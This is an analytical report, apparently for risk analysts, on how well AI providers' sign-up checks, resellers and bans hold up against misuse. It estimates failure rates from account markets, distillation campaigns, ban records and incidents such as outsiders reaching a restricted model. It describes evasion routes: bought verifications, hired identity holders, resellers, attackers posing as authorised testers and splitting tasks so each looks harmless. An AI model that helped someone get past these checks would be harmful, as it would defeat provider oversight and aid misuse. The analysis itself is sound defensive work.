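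**Repeat interval.** The provider should restart the count when it changes the verification software, the supplier or the admission rules. Between changes, spreading the trials over the year is better than running them all in one week. With 61 trials spaced evenly, one falls about every six days, so a fault that let everyone in for two weeks would affect at least two of them. Spacing also makes the test harder for reviewers to recognise, which is why Findley and colleagues left at least three months between emails to the same firm.

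**Consent.** GAO told the NRC about its 2007 test only afterwards, so the NRC could not specially prepare for it. A private tester who did this to an AI provider would probably breach its terms and could be banned or sued. A workable compromise is for a few senior people at the provider, and at any outside company that verifies identities, to agree to the test without telling the reviewers. An independent body should choose the names and dates and keep them secret until it has recorded the results. The agreement should let the body publish the failure rates, whatever they are, once the provider has had time to fix the weaknesses. The shell-company study destroyed all information that could identify individual firms, but an analyst assessing an AI provider needs to know which provider a failure rate describes.

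**Legal limits.** All three programmes either stopped before buying or got official approval. The shell-company researchers bought nothing in the main experiment because signing legal documents in their invented names would have been a crime. GAO's 2007 investigators got price quotes for radioactive material but did not buy it, and the DNA team got the FBI's approval beforehand.

A provider that agrees to a test could waive its own terms, but not the criminal law on forged documents, which differs between countries. Private testers could probably use their real names to submit the honest control applications and those that state a false purpose. They could probably also use borrowed identities if the volunteers, the provider and the lawyers agreed. For forged passports, they would need a government partner, such as the investigations laboratory that supplied the forgeries for the Homeland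 Security tests. Without such a partner, an analyst would have to rely on error rates from laboratory tests of forgeries, which don't account for what the provider's own reviewers might catch or miss.

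## Account markets and resold access

Testing an identity check undercover takes money, legal advice and the provider's consent. Looking up the price of a ready-made account is much easier, and that price limits how much protection the check can give. If anyone can buy an account that has already passed a check for $5, the check costs an attacker about $5, however hard it would be to pass directly. Some purchased accounts turn out not to work, so the expected cost is a little higher:

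cost per working account = price ÷ share of purchases that work

An attacker can also do without an account and pay a reseller, which sends the requests through its own.

### The price of a phone check

Most online platforms text a code to new users to confirm that they have a phone number. Some vendors keep thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes they receive to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek and colleagues, introduces a daily index of what these vendors charge across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

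According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and chose a handful of the ten largest, looking for those that publish both prices and stock and sell verifications of similar quality. A script collects the figures, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to larger stocks. These are asking prices, so they do not show how many verifications people bought.

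A verification typically costs about 50 cents. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules.

Such national rules protect a platform only if the attacker needs a number from that country. WhatsApp and Telegram users can see each other's numbers, so a campaign aimed at one country needs local numbers, and verifications for these platforms cost about a dollar each. A fake Facebook account can use a number from any country, and verifications for Meta average $0.08. AI accounts are more like Facebook accounts, since other users never see the number. If a provider accepts numbers from many countries,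 its protection is limited by the price of the cheapest ones.

The researchers also tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts themselves. They succeeded in 21 per cent of attempts with numbers from one large vendor and more than 90 per cent with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms can often recognise virtual numbers but not those on ordinary SIM cards. These results directly measure how often a sign-up check fails. The phone check has a PFD above 0.9 against buyers using the better vendor, and even the 0.21 for the worse vendor is too high to credit the check as a protection layer. If both vendors charged the average US price and gave no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the worse vendor and $0.29 with the better one.

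The index tracks OpenAI, but its methodology lists no price for OpenAI or any other AI service. Even at the average price in Japan, a phone check would add less than $5 to the cost of an account.

### What a verified identity might cost

The Cambridge index does not cover checks that require a passport and a selfie. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian reports, based on informal conversations and desk research, that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to pass identity checks for others. The closest comparable price she gives is under $30, for iris scans that people in Cambodia and Kenya supplied to the black market around Worldcoin, a project that identifies its users by their eyes.

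The $30 price per identity suggests the order of magnitude for a verified Claude account, though it is not the price of one. Better forgery detection would not raise the price, because the recruits show genuine documents. A lone misuser who needs one account would hardly notice a $30 cost. An operation that needs 24,000 accounts would pay $720,000, compared with $12,000 for phone checks at 50 cents each. Identity checks may therefore hinder large operations more than individuals, although most misuse scenarios are about individuals.

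Fraud by sellers raises the cost of a working account. Okta, which sells login and sign-up security, contacted a vendor who was asking $40 for an account with an AI video service. The vendor falsely promised that the free trial would become a paid membership, and had already been banned from a criminal forum for cheating customers. If only one in four such purchases worked, a working account would cost $160 on average.

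### Access at a tenth of the price

Resellers are also called relays or, in China, transfer stations. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused service to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries. According to Qian, resellers still openly advertise access to Chinese developers, students and hobbyists at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. She writes that she uses Claude from mainland China and has not triggered an identity check.

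English-language resellers also exist. Okta describes one that charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price and took payment in cryptocurrency. A status page that its operators had left exposed listed 881 users.

Customers who buy through a reseller may pay a tenth of the provider's full price and avoid identity checks, such as having to show a passport. The discount is a poor measure of how easy the provider's checks are to pass, because it has several other sources. Resellers use up free trial credit, divide flat-rate subscriptions among several people, and sometimes pay with stolen cards. They can also answer with a cheaper model, or save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Several Chinese developers say the saved conversations bring in the real profit, though Qian could not establish how common this is.

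A customer with something to hide therefore gives a stranger a copy of every request. This might deter some criminals who would have been willing to use someone else's passport to pass an identity check, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

### Whether buyers get the real model

Resellers would be less of a problem if they rarely supplied the model they advertise. Two academic audits in 2026 tested this.

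*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first examined code published with papers from two AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used a commercial language model, 21 accessed it through at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then identified 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 papers. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the resellers, and four of the 17 have since closed.

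The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, using software that identifies a model from its answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the advertised model. The software wrongly flagged 3 per cent of genuine models in a controlled test, so such errors would explain only about one of the 11. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled a small, freely downloadable Chinese model.

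In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. All were open to individuals, and most had a minimum deposit of $15 or less. The researchers asked the relays and the official services the same factual questions and compared how many answers were correct. In the first round, they flagged 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. The sample was not random, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy.

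The test could not distinguish the other 11 relays' answers from the official ones. Some may still have swapped models part of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from a cheaper OpenAI model, the test detected the swaps in only 4 per cent of simulations. But a relay that uses the real model for three requests out of four still gives a misuser most of what they want. A persistent buyer can also try several relays and keep the best, so analysts should not treat model substitution as a safeguard.

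### Why one reseller defeats several measures

The provider's access measures apply to whoever holds the account. When access is resold, the account holder is the reseller, and the provider never deals directly with the person who writes the requests.

| Measure | Whom or what it applies to | Effect on the reseller's customer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The reseller, who accepts it | The customer may never see it |
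| Identity check | The account holder | The customer shows no document |
| Regional restriction | The location of the reseller's server | The provider does not see the customer's location |
| Tier permission | The reseller's account | The customer gets whatever that account allows |
| Account ban | One of the reseller's accounts | The reseller moves the customer to another |

All five measures fail together when an attacker buys access from a reseller, which makes resale a common-cause failure like the hijacked accounts in the risk models. Each measure then has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) close to 1, and a stricter identity check helps only if it stops the reseller from getting accounts.

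Filters that examine a request's content still work, because every request must reach the provider's model. Monitoring for patterns in one person's behaviour works less well, because a reseller may spread one customer's requests over many accounts or mix many customers in one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions, among its biology cases, an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

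Accounts on restricted tiers may be harder to resell than ordinary ones, since a reseller cannot open approved accounts in bulk. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to copy the capabilities of Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. This is weak evidence that restricted tiers prevent resale, because companies that copy models may have found the public ones good enough, and one approved account shared with outsiders would be hard to notice.

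### The distillation campaigns

The largest reported failures of sign-up control at an AI provider involve distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a request with its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

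Anthropic's September report contains larger numbers and more companies.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
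| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The account counts do not always cover the whole period. Moonshot's 5,380, for example, come from a ten-day episode. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in that time and showed the customers Claude's answers. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so a daily limit on each account would have made no difference. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

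When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the pool belonged to a reseller with several large customers.

An earlier letter from Anthropic to two US senators gives different figures for Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the letter, dated 10 June, described about 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the September report must have come after 5 June, at more than 2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace around the time Anthropic complained about it, or the June count missed much of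 the traffic. The September report does not explain the difference, or how the 25,000 accounts relate to the pool of nearly 5,000.

Two other companies had less need to create fake accounts themselves. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that does not disclose its owner. Because the reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none of MiniMax's own, Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect training data. If so, the reseller's customers were supplying training data to a competitor of Anthropic, and an identity check on any of them would have shown an ordinary developer.

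### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar accusations from the US government on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and said companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. That defence leaves open whether the accounts were fraudulent.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the article appeared. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who described the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's technology. SenseTime was not among the accused at the time. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’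 by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw no evidence for US claims about how Moonshot had built one of its models.

Anthropic is the only source for the account counts. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. When *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the first accusations in February, Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits in which a court could examine the evidence. OpenAI, another competitor, has now also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

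Anthropic can count the accounts in its own records, and it has little reason to exaggerate how many got past its checks. To identify the companies using them, it relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. If it identified the wrong companies, the failures would belong to a different attacker class, but the sign-up checks would still have failed.

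### Linking accounts and checking on suspicion

After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for the sign-up routes that fraudsters had used most: educational accounts, startups and security research programmes. Trusted-access schemes could attract the same abuse, since the security research route was also meant for people who deserve more trust.

Anthropic now also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning them one at a time. The advantage is easiest to see from the size of a reseller's pool:

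accounts in the pool = accounts opened per day × average days each survives

A reseller that keeps 5,000 accounts, each lasting 50 days, would have to open 100 a day, which would cost $3,000 at $30 per identity. If the provider closed accounts after five days on average, the reseller would need 1,000 new ones a day, at a cost of $30,000. A large company might pay that, but a reseller with 881 customers could not. If the provider found the whole pool and closed it at once, the reseller would lose $150,000 worth of accounts and have nothing to sell until it replaced them. Closing a pool works only if the provider also finds the reserves, as Alibaba's quick move to a second pool shows.

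Anthropic's other main response is to ask for identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and to ban accounts whose users do not provide it. A check during use can catch resold accounts that passed a check at sign-up, because someone who sold their identity once may not be available for another selfie months later. But Anthropic makes these checks only on accounts it already suspects.

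Okta recommends raising resellers' costs by requiring a passkey at sign-up and replacing permanent API keys with short-lived credentials. It says it has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but accepts that they will not stop a determined person from opening an account by hand. Okta sells products for both measures.

### The attempts nobody has counted

None of these account counts is enough to calculate a failure rate, because Anthropic does not publish how many fraudulent sign-ups its checks stopped. If the checks stopped 6,000 attempts and missed the 24,000 accounts in the February report, the PFD would be 0.8. If they stopped 2.4 million, it would be 0.01. The 24,000 also excludes any accounts that Anthropic has not detected.

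Okta counted over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service between June 2023 and July 2026, but does not report how many succeeded.

Even a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 per attempt would have made little difference in February, because the attackers would still have had their 24,000 accounts. When an attacker can automate sign-ups, the analyst needs to estimate the probability that the attacker gets enough accounts for their purpose, however many attempts that takes. Every laboratory in Anthropic's reports got enough accounts, but the reports would probably not include a laboratory that tried and failed. Until a provider publishes data on attackers' failed attempts, the cautious PFD for sign-up checks against well-funded organisations is 1.

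## Providers' ban records: how many accounts, and how late

If someone gets past the sign-up checks, a provider can still close the account once it notices the misuse. An analyst may credit that ban as a protection layer only if detection, investigation and closure all finish within the maximum allowable response time. A later ban ends the misuse and may spare other victims, but it does not prevent the harm in the scenario. Providers publish many figures on how many accounts they ban but far fewer on how quickly.

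### What the totals count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is roughly one in ten appeals and 0.4 per cent of all bans. The true share of wrongful bans may be higher, because some wrongly banned users will not have appealed. Appeals also don't measure the misuse that Anthropic missed, because only banned users appeal.

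The total includes accounts banned for breaching the usage policy, the terms of service or the rules on supported countries. Each account counts once regardless of the offence, so a student who used Claude from an unsupported country counts the same as an extortionist, and a reseller with 5,000 fake accounts adds 5,000 to the total. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) instead counts networks, each as one however many accounts it held, and gives a total of over 40 disrupted and reported since February 2024.

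*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model could help, and up to 30 on the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

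Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in average risk. The choice of sample could also explain it, because the 832 accounts are a subset of the bans, chosen because investigators knew enough about them to classify their methods. If Anthropic's automated systems began closing simple cases before anyone had written much about them, those cases would drop out of the sample and the average risk would rise, even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

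The study also suggests how late the bans came. Some 560 of the accounts, or 67 per cent, sought help with writing malware, which attackers usually do before an attack. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a victim's network. A ban is most likely to prevent an attack by the first group, although they keep any malware they have already finished. Most of the second group had probably broken into a network before Anthropic closed their accounts. Their average risk score was also higher, at 56.4 compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, so bans may come latest for some of the most dangerous users.

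### Why a count of bans gives no failure rate

For a given type of misuse, the PFD of banning is

PFD = (misusers banned too late + misusers never banned) ÷ all misusers

A count of bans doesn't separate timely bans from late ones, and it leaves out misusers the provider never banned. Suppose each of the 832 banned accounts belonged to a different person. If every ban came in time and Anthropic missed 92 other misusers, the PFD would be 0.1. If half the bans came too late and it missed 168 others, the PFD would be 0.58. If it missed 8,000, the PFD would be at least 0.9, however timely the bans were. The published count is consistent with all three cases. A rising count could mean better detection or more misuse.

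To estimate how many seriously misused accounts a provider has missed, investigators could read a random sample of the accounts that are still open. If they read 30,000 and found no serious misuse, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 open accounts was a missed case. On a service with 50 million accounts, there could still be up to 5,000 missed cases. The investigators would also have read the conversations of 30,000 people who showed no sign of serious misuse.

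A targeted search requires less reading. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If Anthropic published how many of the worrying efforts its monitoring had already flagged, analysts could calculate a detection rate for that group.

Tips from outsiders give another estimate of a provider's detection rate. Suppose journalists and other companies report 50 misuse networks to a provider, which has already banned 30 of them. If the outsiders found the networks independently of the provider's monitoring, its detection rate is about 60 per cent, and the PFD is at least 0.4. Outsiders mostly notice operations that have become visible, so the estimate would not apply to a laboratory project that stays hidden.

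Some detections begin with such tips. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian operator who was using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Neither company says how many of its other investigations began with a tip.

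### What the providers disclose about timing

Case studies give some of the dates missing from the totals. The table draws on Anthropic's September report, OpenAI's account of the Cambodian network and three other documents: Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). A dash means the provider gives no date or figure. "By" marks the latest possible date, based on when the provider published the case or the period the report covered.

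| Case | Provider | First misuse | Detected | Banned | Already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, run largely by AI | Anthropic | – | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| Russian espionage group | Anthropic | – | – | By August 2026 | Email taken from at least eight organisations |
| Extortion group with a stolen key | Anthropic | – | – | By August 2026 | About three weeks of attacks using that key |
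| Lone hacktivist with stolen keys | Anthropic | Spring 2026 | – | By August 2026 | Access to at least 14 organisations |
| Russian drone-swarm developers | Anthropic | Mid-May 2026 | – | By August 2026 | Core software written |
| Chikungunya research platform | Anthropic | – | May 2026 | May 2026 | Service running for dozens of researchers |
| Bird flu researcher | Anthropic | – | May 2026 | By August 2026 | Several weeks of help with planning and data |
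| Orthopoxvirus grant, through a reseller | Anthropic | – | – | By August 2026 | Complete application drafted |
| Venom toxin designs | Anthropic | – | – | May 2026 | Toxin atlas and design software |
| Redesign of known toxins | Anthropic | – | – | May 2026 | Several research projects |
| Smear campaign against a Japanese politician | OpenAI | Mid-October 2025 | – | By February 2026 | Campaign launched without ChatGPT |
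| Cambodian scam network | OpenAI | – | – | By July 2026 | Possibly hundreds of people targeted |
| Phone malware that used Gemini | Google | – | – | By May 2026 | – |

No row has dates for first misuse, detection and closure, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the full response time for any of these cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, does date the earliest activity the company saw in one recent distillation campaign to the first week of July.

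The table may exaggerate the usual delay. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases over typical ones, and an account that software closes within a minute is unlikely to become a case study. The table could also understate the delay, because the companies can only report misuse they eventually found.

The espionage campaign of September 2025 has the most complete timeline. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms running authorised tests, and split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic says these tactics let them avoid notice long enough to launch the campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them.

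According to Anthropic, Claude typically needed one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and look around inside, and two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents. Together these two stages take three to ten hours, plus the time spent collecting passwords in between. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation and close the attackers' accounts, at least 24 times as long as the two stages combined. Some accounts may have closed on the first day, but the attackers were apparently also passing their access on to other teams, and banning Claude accounts does not remove anyone from a victim's network.

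The Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers its activity consistent with public reporting on the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt any program that was detected. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A ban would have stopped the rebuilding, at least until the group found another model, but could not have recovered the records.

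### Hours compared with months

The extortion group's members, suspected affiliates of a collective called ShinyHunters, worked even faster. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. At another victim, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole AI keys from their victims and used one for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain. To catch the use of a stolen key, the provider has to notice a change in an existing customer's behaviour instead of a suspicious new account.

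Suppose a misuser needs the AI model for time *M*, the chance of a ban is the same in every hour of misuse, and the average time to a ban is *T*. The probability that the misuser is still active after time *M* is then e^(−M/T), which is the ban's PFD. To reach a PFD of 0.1, the provider would have to ban misusers within an average of *M* divided by 2.3. The durations in the first four rows of the next table come from Anthropic's cases. The last row and the ten-day average are assumptions.

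| What the misuser wants | Help needed for | PFD if a ban takes ten days on average | Average time to a ban for a PFD of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft grant application for virus research | 1 hour | 0.996 | 26 minutes |
| Control of a victim's cloud systems | 3 hours | 0.99 | 1.3 hours |
| A copied and sorted database | 6 hours | 0.98 | 2.6 hours |
| A series of attacks with one stolen key | 3 weeks | 0.12 | 9 days |
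| Advice throughout a laboratory project | 3 months | 0.0001 | 39 days |

A ban that takes days gives practically no protection against data theft. Only automatic blocking could meet the limits in the first three rows. Even a slow investigation works very well against a three-month project if the provider eventually detects everyone, as the figure of 0.0001 assumes. If the provider never notices a fifth of such projects, the PFD cannot fall below 0.2, however fast the bans are.

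The last row also holds only if the misuser needs advice for the whole three months. To prevent the harm, a ban must come before the misuser gets the last answer they need, which could be on the first day. A referral to the police can come later and still work, because officers can act at any time before the attack. For slow biological harms, the referral may matter more than the ban, and it would need its own PFD.

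Influence campaigns often give providers more time to act because they have to build an audience. Anthropic says it disrupted several campaigns before they had an audience, and that most of the content it found attracted little or no genuine engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake expert community that also appears to have reached relatively few people. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that an Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names before OpenAI announced the bans in October.

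Scams have no single deadline, since each victim is a separate harm. In its February report, OpenAI says a fake dating agency run from Cambodia was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. At 300 a month, closing the operation one day earlier would spare about ten people. If a scam would otherwise have lasted a year, a ban after three months prevents three-quarters of the losses. An analyst should record this as fewer victims per year, not as a PFD of 0.25, which would wrongly suggest that the people defrauded in the first three months also had some protection.

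### Five biology investigations

The five biology cases test the idea that slow work gives a provider time to ban an account. Anthropic does not say that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds the names of their countries and institutions. It investigated because the same results could help someone develop a vaccine or medicine, or make an organism or toxin more dangerous.

In May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions and used a service that kept no record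 of the requests.

The filter had stopped the original request immediately. Anthropic banned every associated account that month, but the platform's operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using ordinary consumer subscriptions opened under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partner services that retain no data. The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its results.

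The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project was about how the virus adapts to mammals, and the plan included introducing mutations linked to airborne spread. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used only two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical and that the research was at a very early stage. If so, the ban came well before any result, but the research group probably already had virus samples and could continue without Claude.

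The orthopoxvirus case came through the reseller account with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Orthopoxviruses include the virus that causes smallpox. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application, including the hypothesis, experiments and statistics, in about an hour. The filter did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The account had been opened shortly before with a random email address, and its operators logged in through proxies they shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. That link might have allowed Anthropic to close the account before the customer used it, but Anthropic does not say when it noticed it.

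In the remaining two cases, researchers in state-supported programmes designed or modified toxins, mostly with medical aims. Claude helped with nearly everything. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons of mass harm, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic closed the accounts in May for breaking its rules on supported countries. That reason would not have applied to a similar project in a supported country.

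### What bans achieve afterwards

A banned user has to spend time or money getting back in. If an account survives for *S* days on average and its owner needs *R* days to replace it, bans keep that person out for R ÷ (S + R) of the time. With 30 days of use and three days to return, that share is 9 per cent. If the provider closed accounts after three days, it would be half. To cut the person's access to a tenth of the time, the provider would have to close each account within eight hours.

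Many misusers need much less than three days. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers now use automated tools to register new accounts and switch between them. The phone malware in the table, PROMPTSPY, used Gemini to work out how to operate the infected phone, and its operators could remotely send it a new Gemini key when Google disabled one. OpenAI also reports that a likely Russian influence operation returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption.

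Other misusers don't return, because they have an alternative. A consultant who apparently worked for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the finished system ran on local models, so closing the account did not affect it. Google found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. They had almost certainly developed the exploit with AI, but probably not with Gemini, so no ban by Google could have prevented that. Google's researchers told the software's maker about the flaw, and this may have stopped the attack.

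Bans hinder people more when they still depend on the model. An engineering group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. After a test launch apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The ban took that help away, although Anthropic has evidence that the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

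Investigations also produce intelligence. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead. From this and similar requests, OpenAI learned of a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI does not say whether it deliberately left the user's account open after the refusal. If it had banned the user immediately, it would not have seen the status report, and the ban would probably not have stopped the campaign. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which may have limited the campaign more than a ban from ChatGPT would have.

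The same choice arises in any investigation, because watching an account for longer reveals more about its owner but also gives the owner more help from the model. Leaving the account open is easier to justify when the model refuses the dangerous requests, as it did in the Takaichi case, than during a data theft, when every extra hour may mean another victim.

Providers can pass what they learn to people with more power to act. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with governments and the other AI companies involved, and OpenAI sent information about the Cambodian network to the authorities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. These referrals are a strong reason to keep investigating and banning accounts. To count referrals as a protection layer, an analyst would need to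 know how often and how quickly the authorities acted, but the providers do not report either for these cases.

### Anthropic's conclusion for biology

Anthropic concludes from the five cases that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". It argues that filters act only on the content of a request, and experts ask the same questions whether they want to cure a disease or cause one. A filter strict enough to stop the toxin projects would also block ordinary drug research. Anthropic therefore wants to combine filters for the most dangerous content with checks on users and their institutions, and to keep enough data to detect misuse later.

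The timing evidence supports the first half of this argument. If useful expert work takes an hour, a ban will nearly always come too late, so a provider has to decide whom to trust before the first answer. The data requirement also follows from the cases, since the chikungunya researchers used services that kept no records.

The cases are weaker evidence that trusted-user programmes would work. Anthropic says none of them involved its Fable or Mythos models, but a short record with no detected misuse can't establish a failure rate. The people involved were working scientists, and at least some belonged to real institutions and had state funding. A reviewer who asked only for proof of a laboratory and a research project might have admitted them. To turn them away, the programme would have needed to judge the country, the institution's military links or the purpose of the work. Anthropic's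 investigators found the purpose hard to judge even though they could read the conversations.

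## Incident reports: three ways access controls failed

Providers' ban records cover only the misuse that providers caught. An accident investigator starts from a known failure and asks which safeguard people were relying on, how it failed, who noticed, how long that took, and what other safeguard would still have worked. Three incidents from 2026 suit this approach. Outsiders used a restricted Claude model, a banned ChatGPT user opened a second account before carrying out a mass shooting, and a thief took over Claude accounts whose owners had already logged in.

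One incident proves that a way around a safeguard exists. An analyst then has to include that route in the estimate and can no longer treat the layers it defeats together as independent. But one incident cannot show how often the route works, because nobody knows how many others tried and failed. A check that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in 10,000 can each produce a single news story.

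### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group of outsiders gained access the same day. They belonged to a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported the breach on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access by then, but the starting date may rest largely on the group's own account.

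Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with an informed guess about the model's online location. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

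Everyone was relying on admission, Anthropic's choice of which organisations could use Mythos. The group bypassed this control without ever applying, so how well Anthropic chose made no difference. Testers would not have found this route by submitting false applications, however many they sent.

David Lindner, a security executive at the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports the general point. If 3,000 people have access, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak within a year is

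1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

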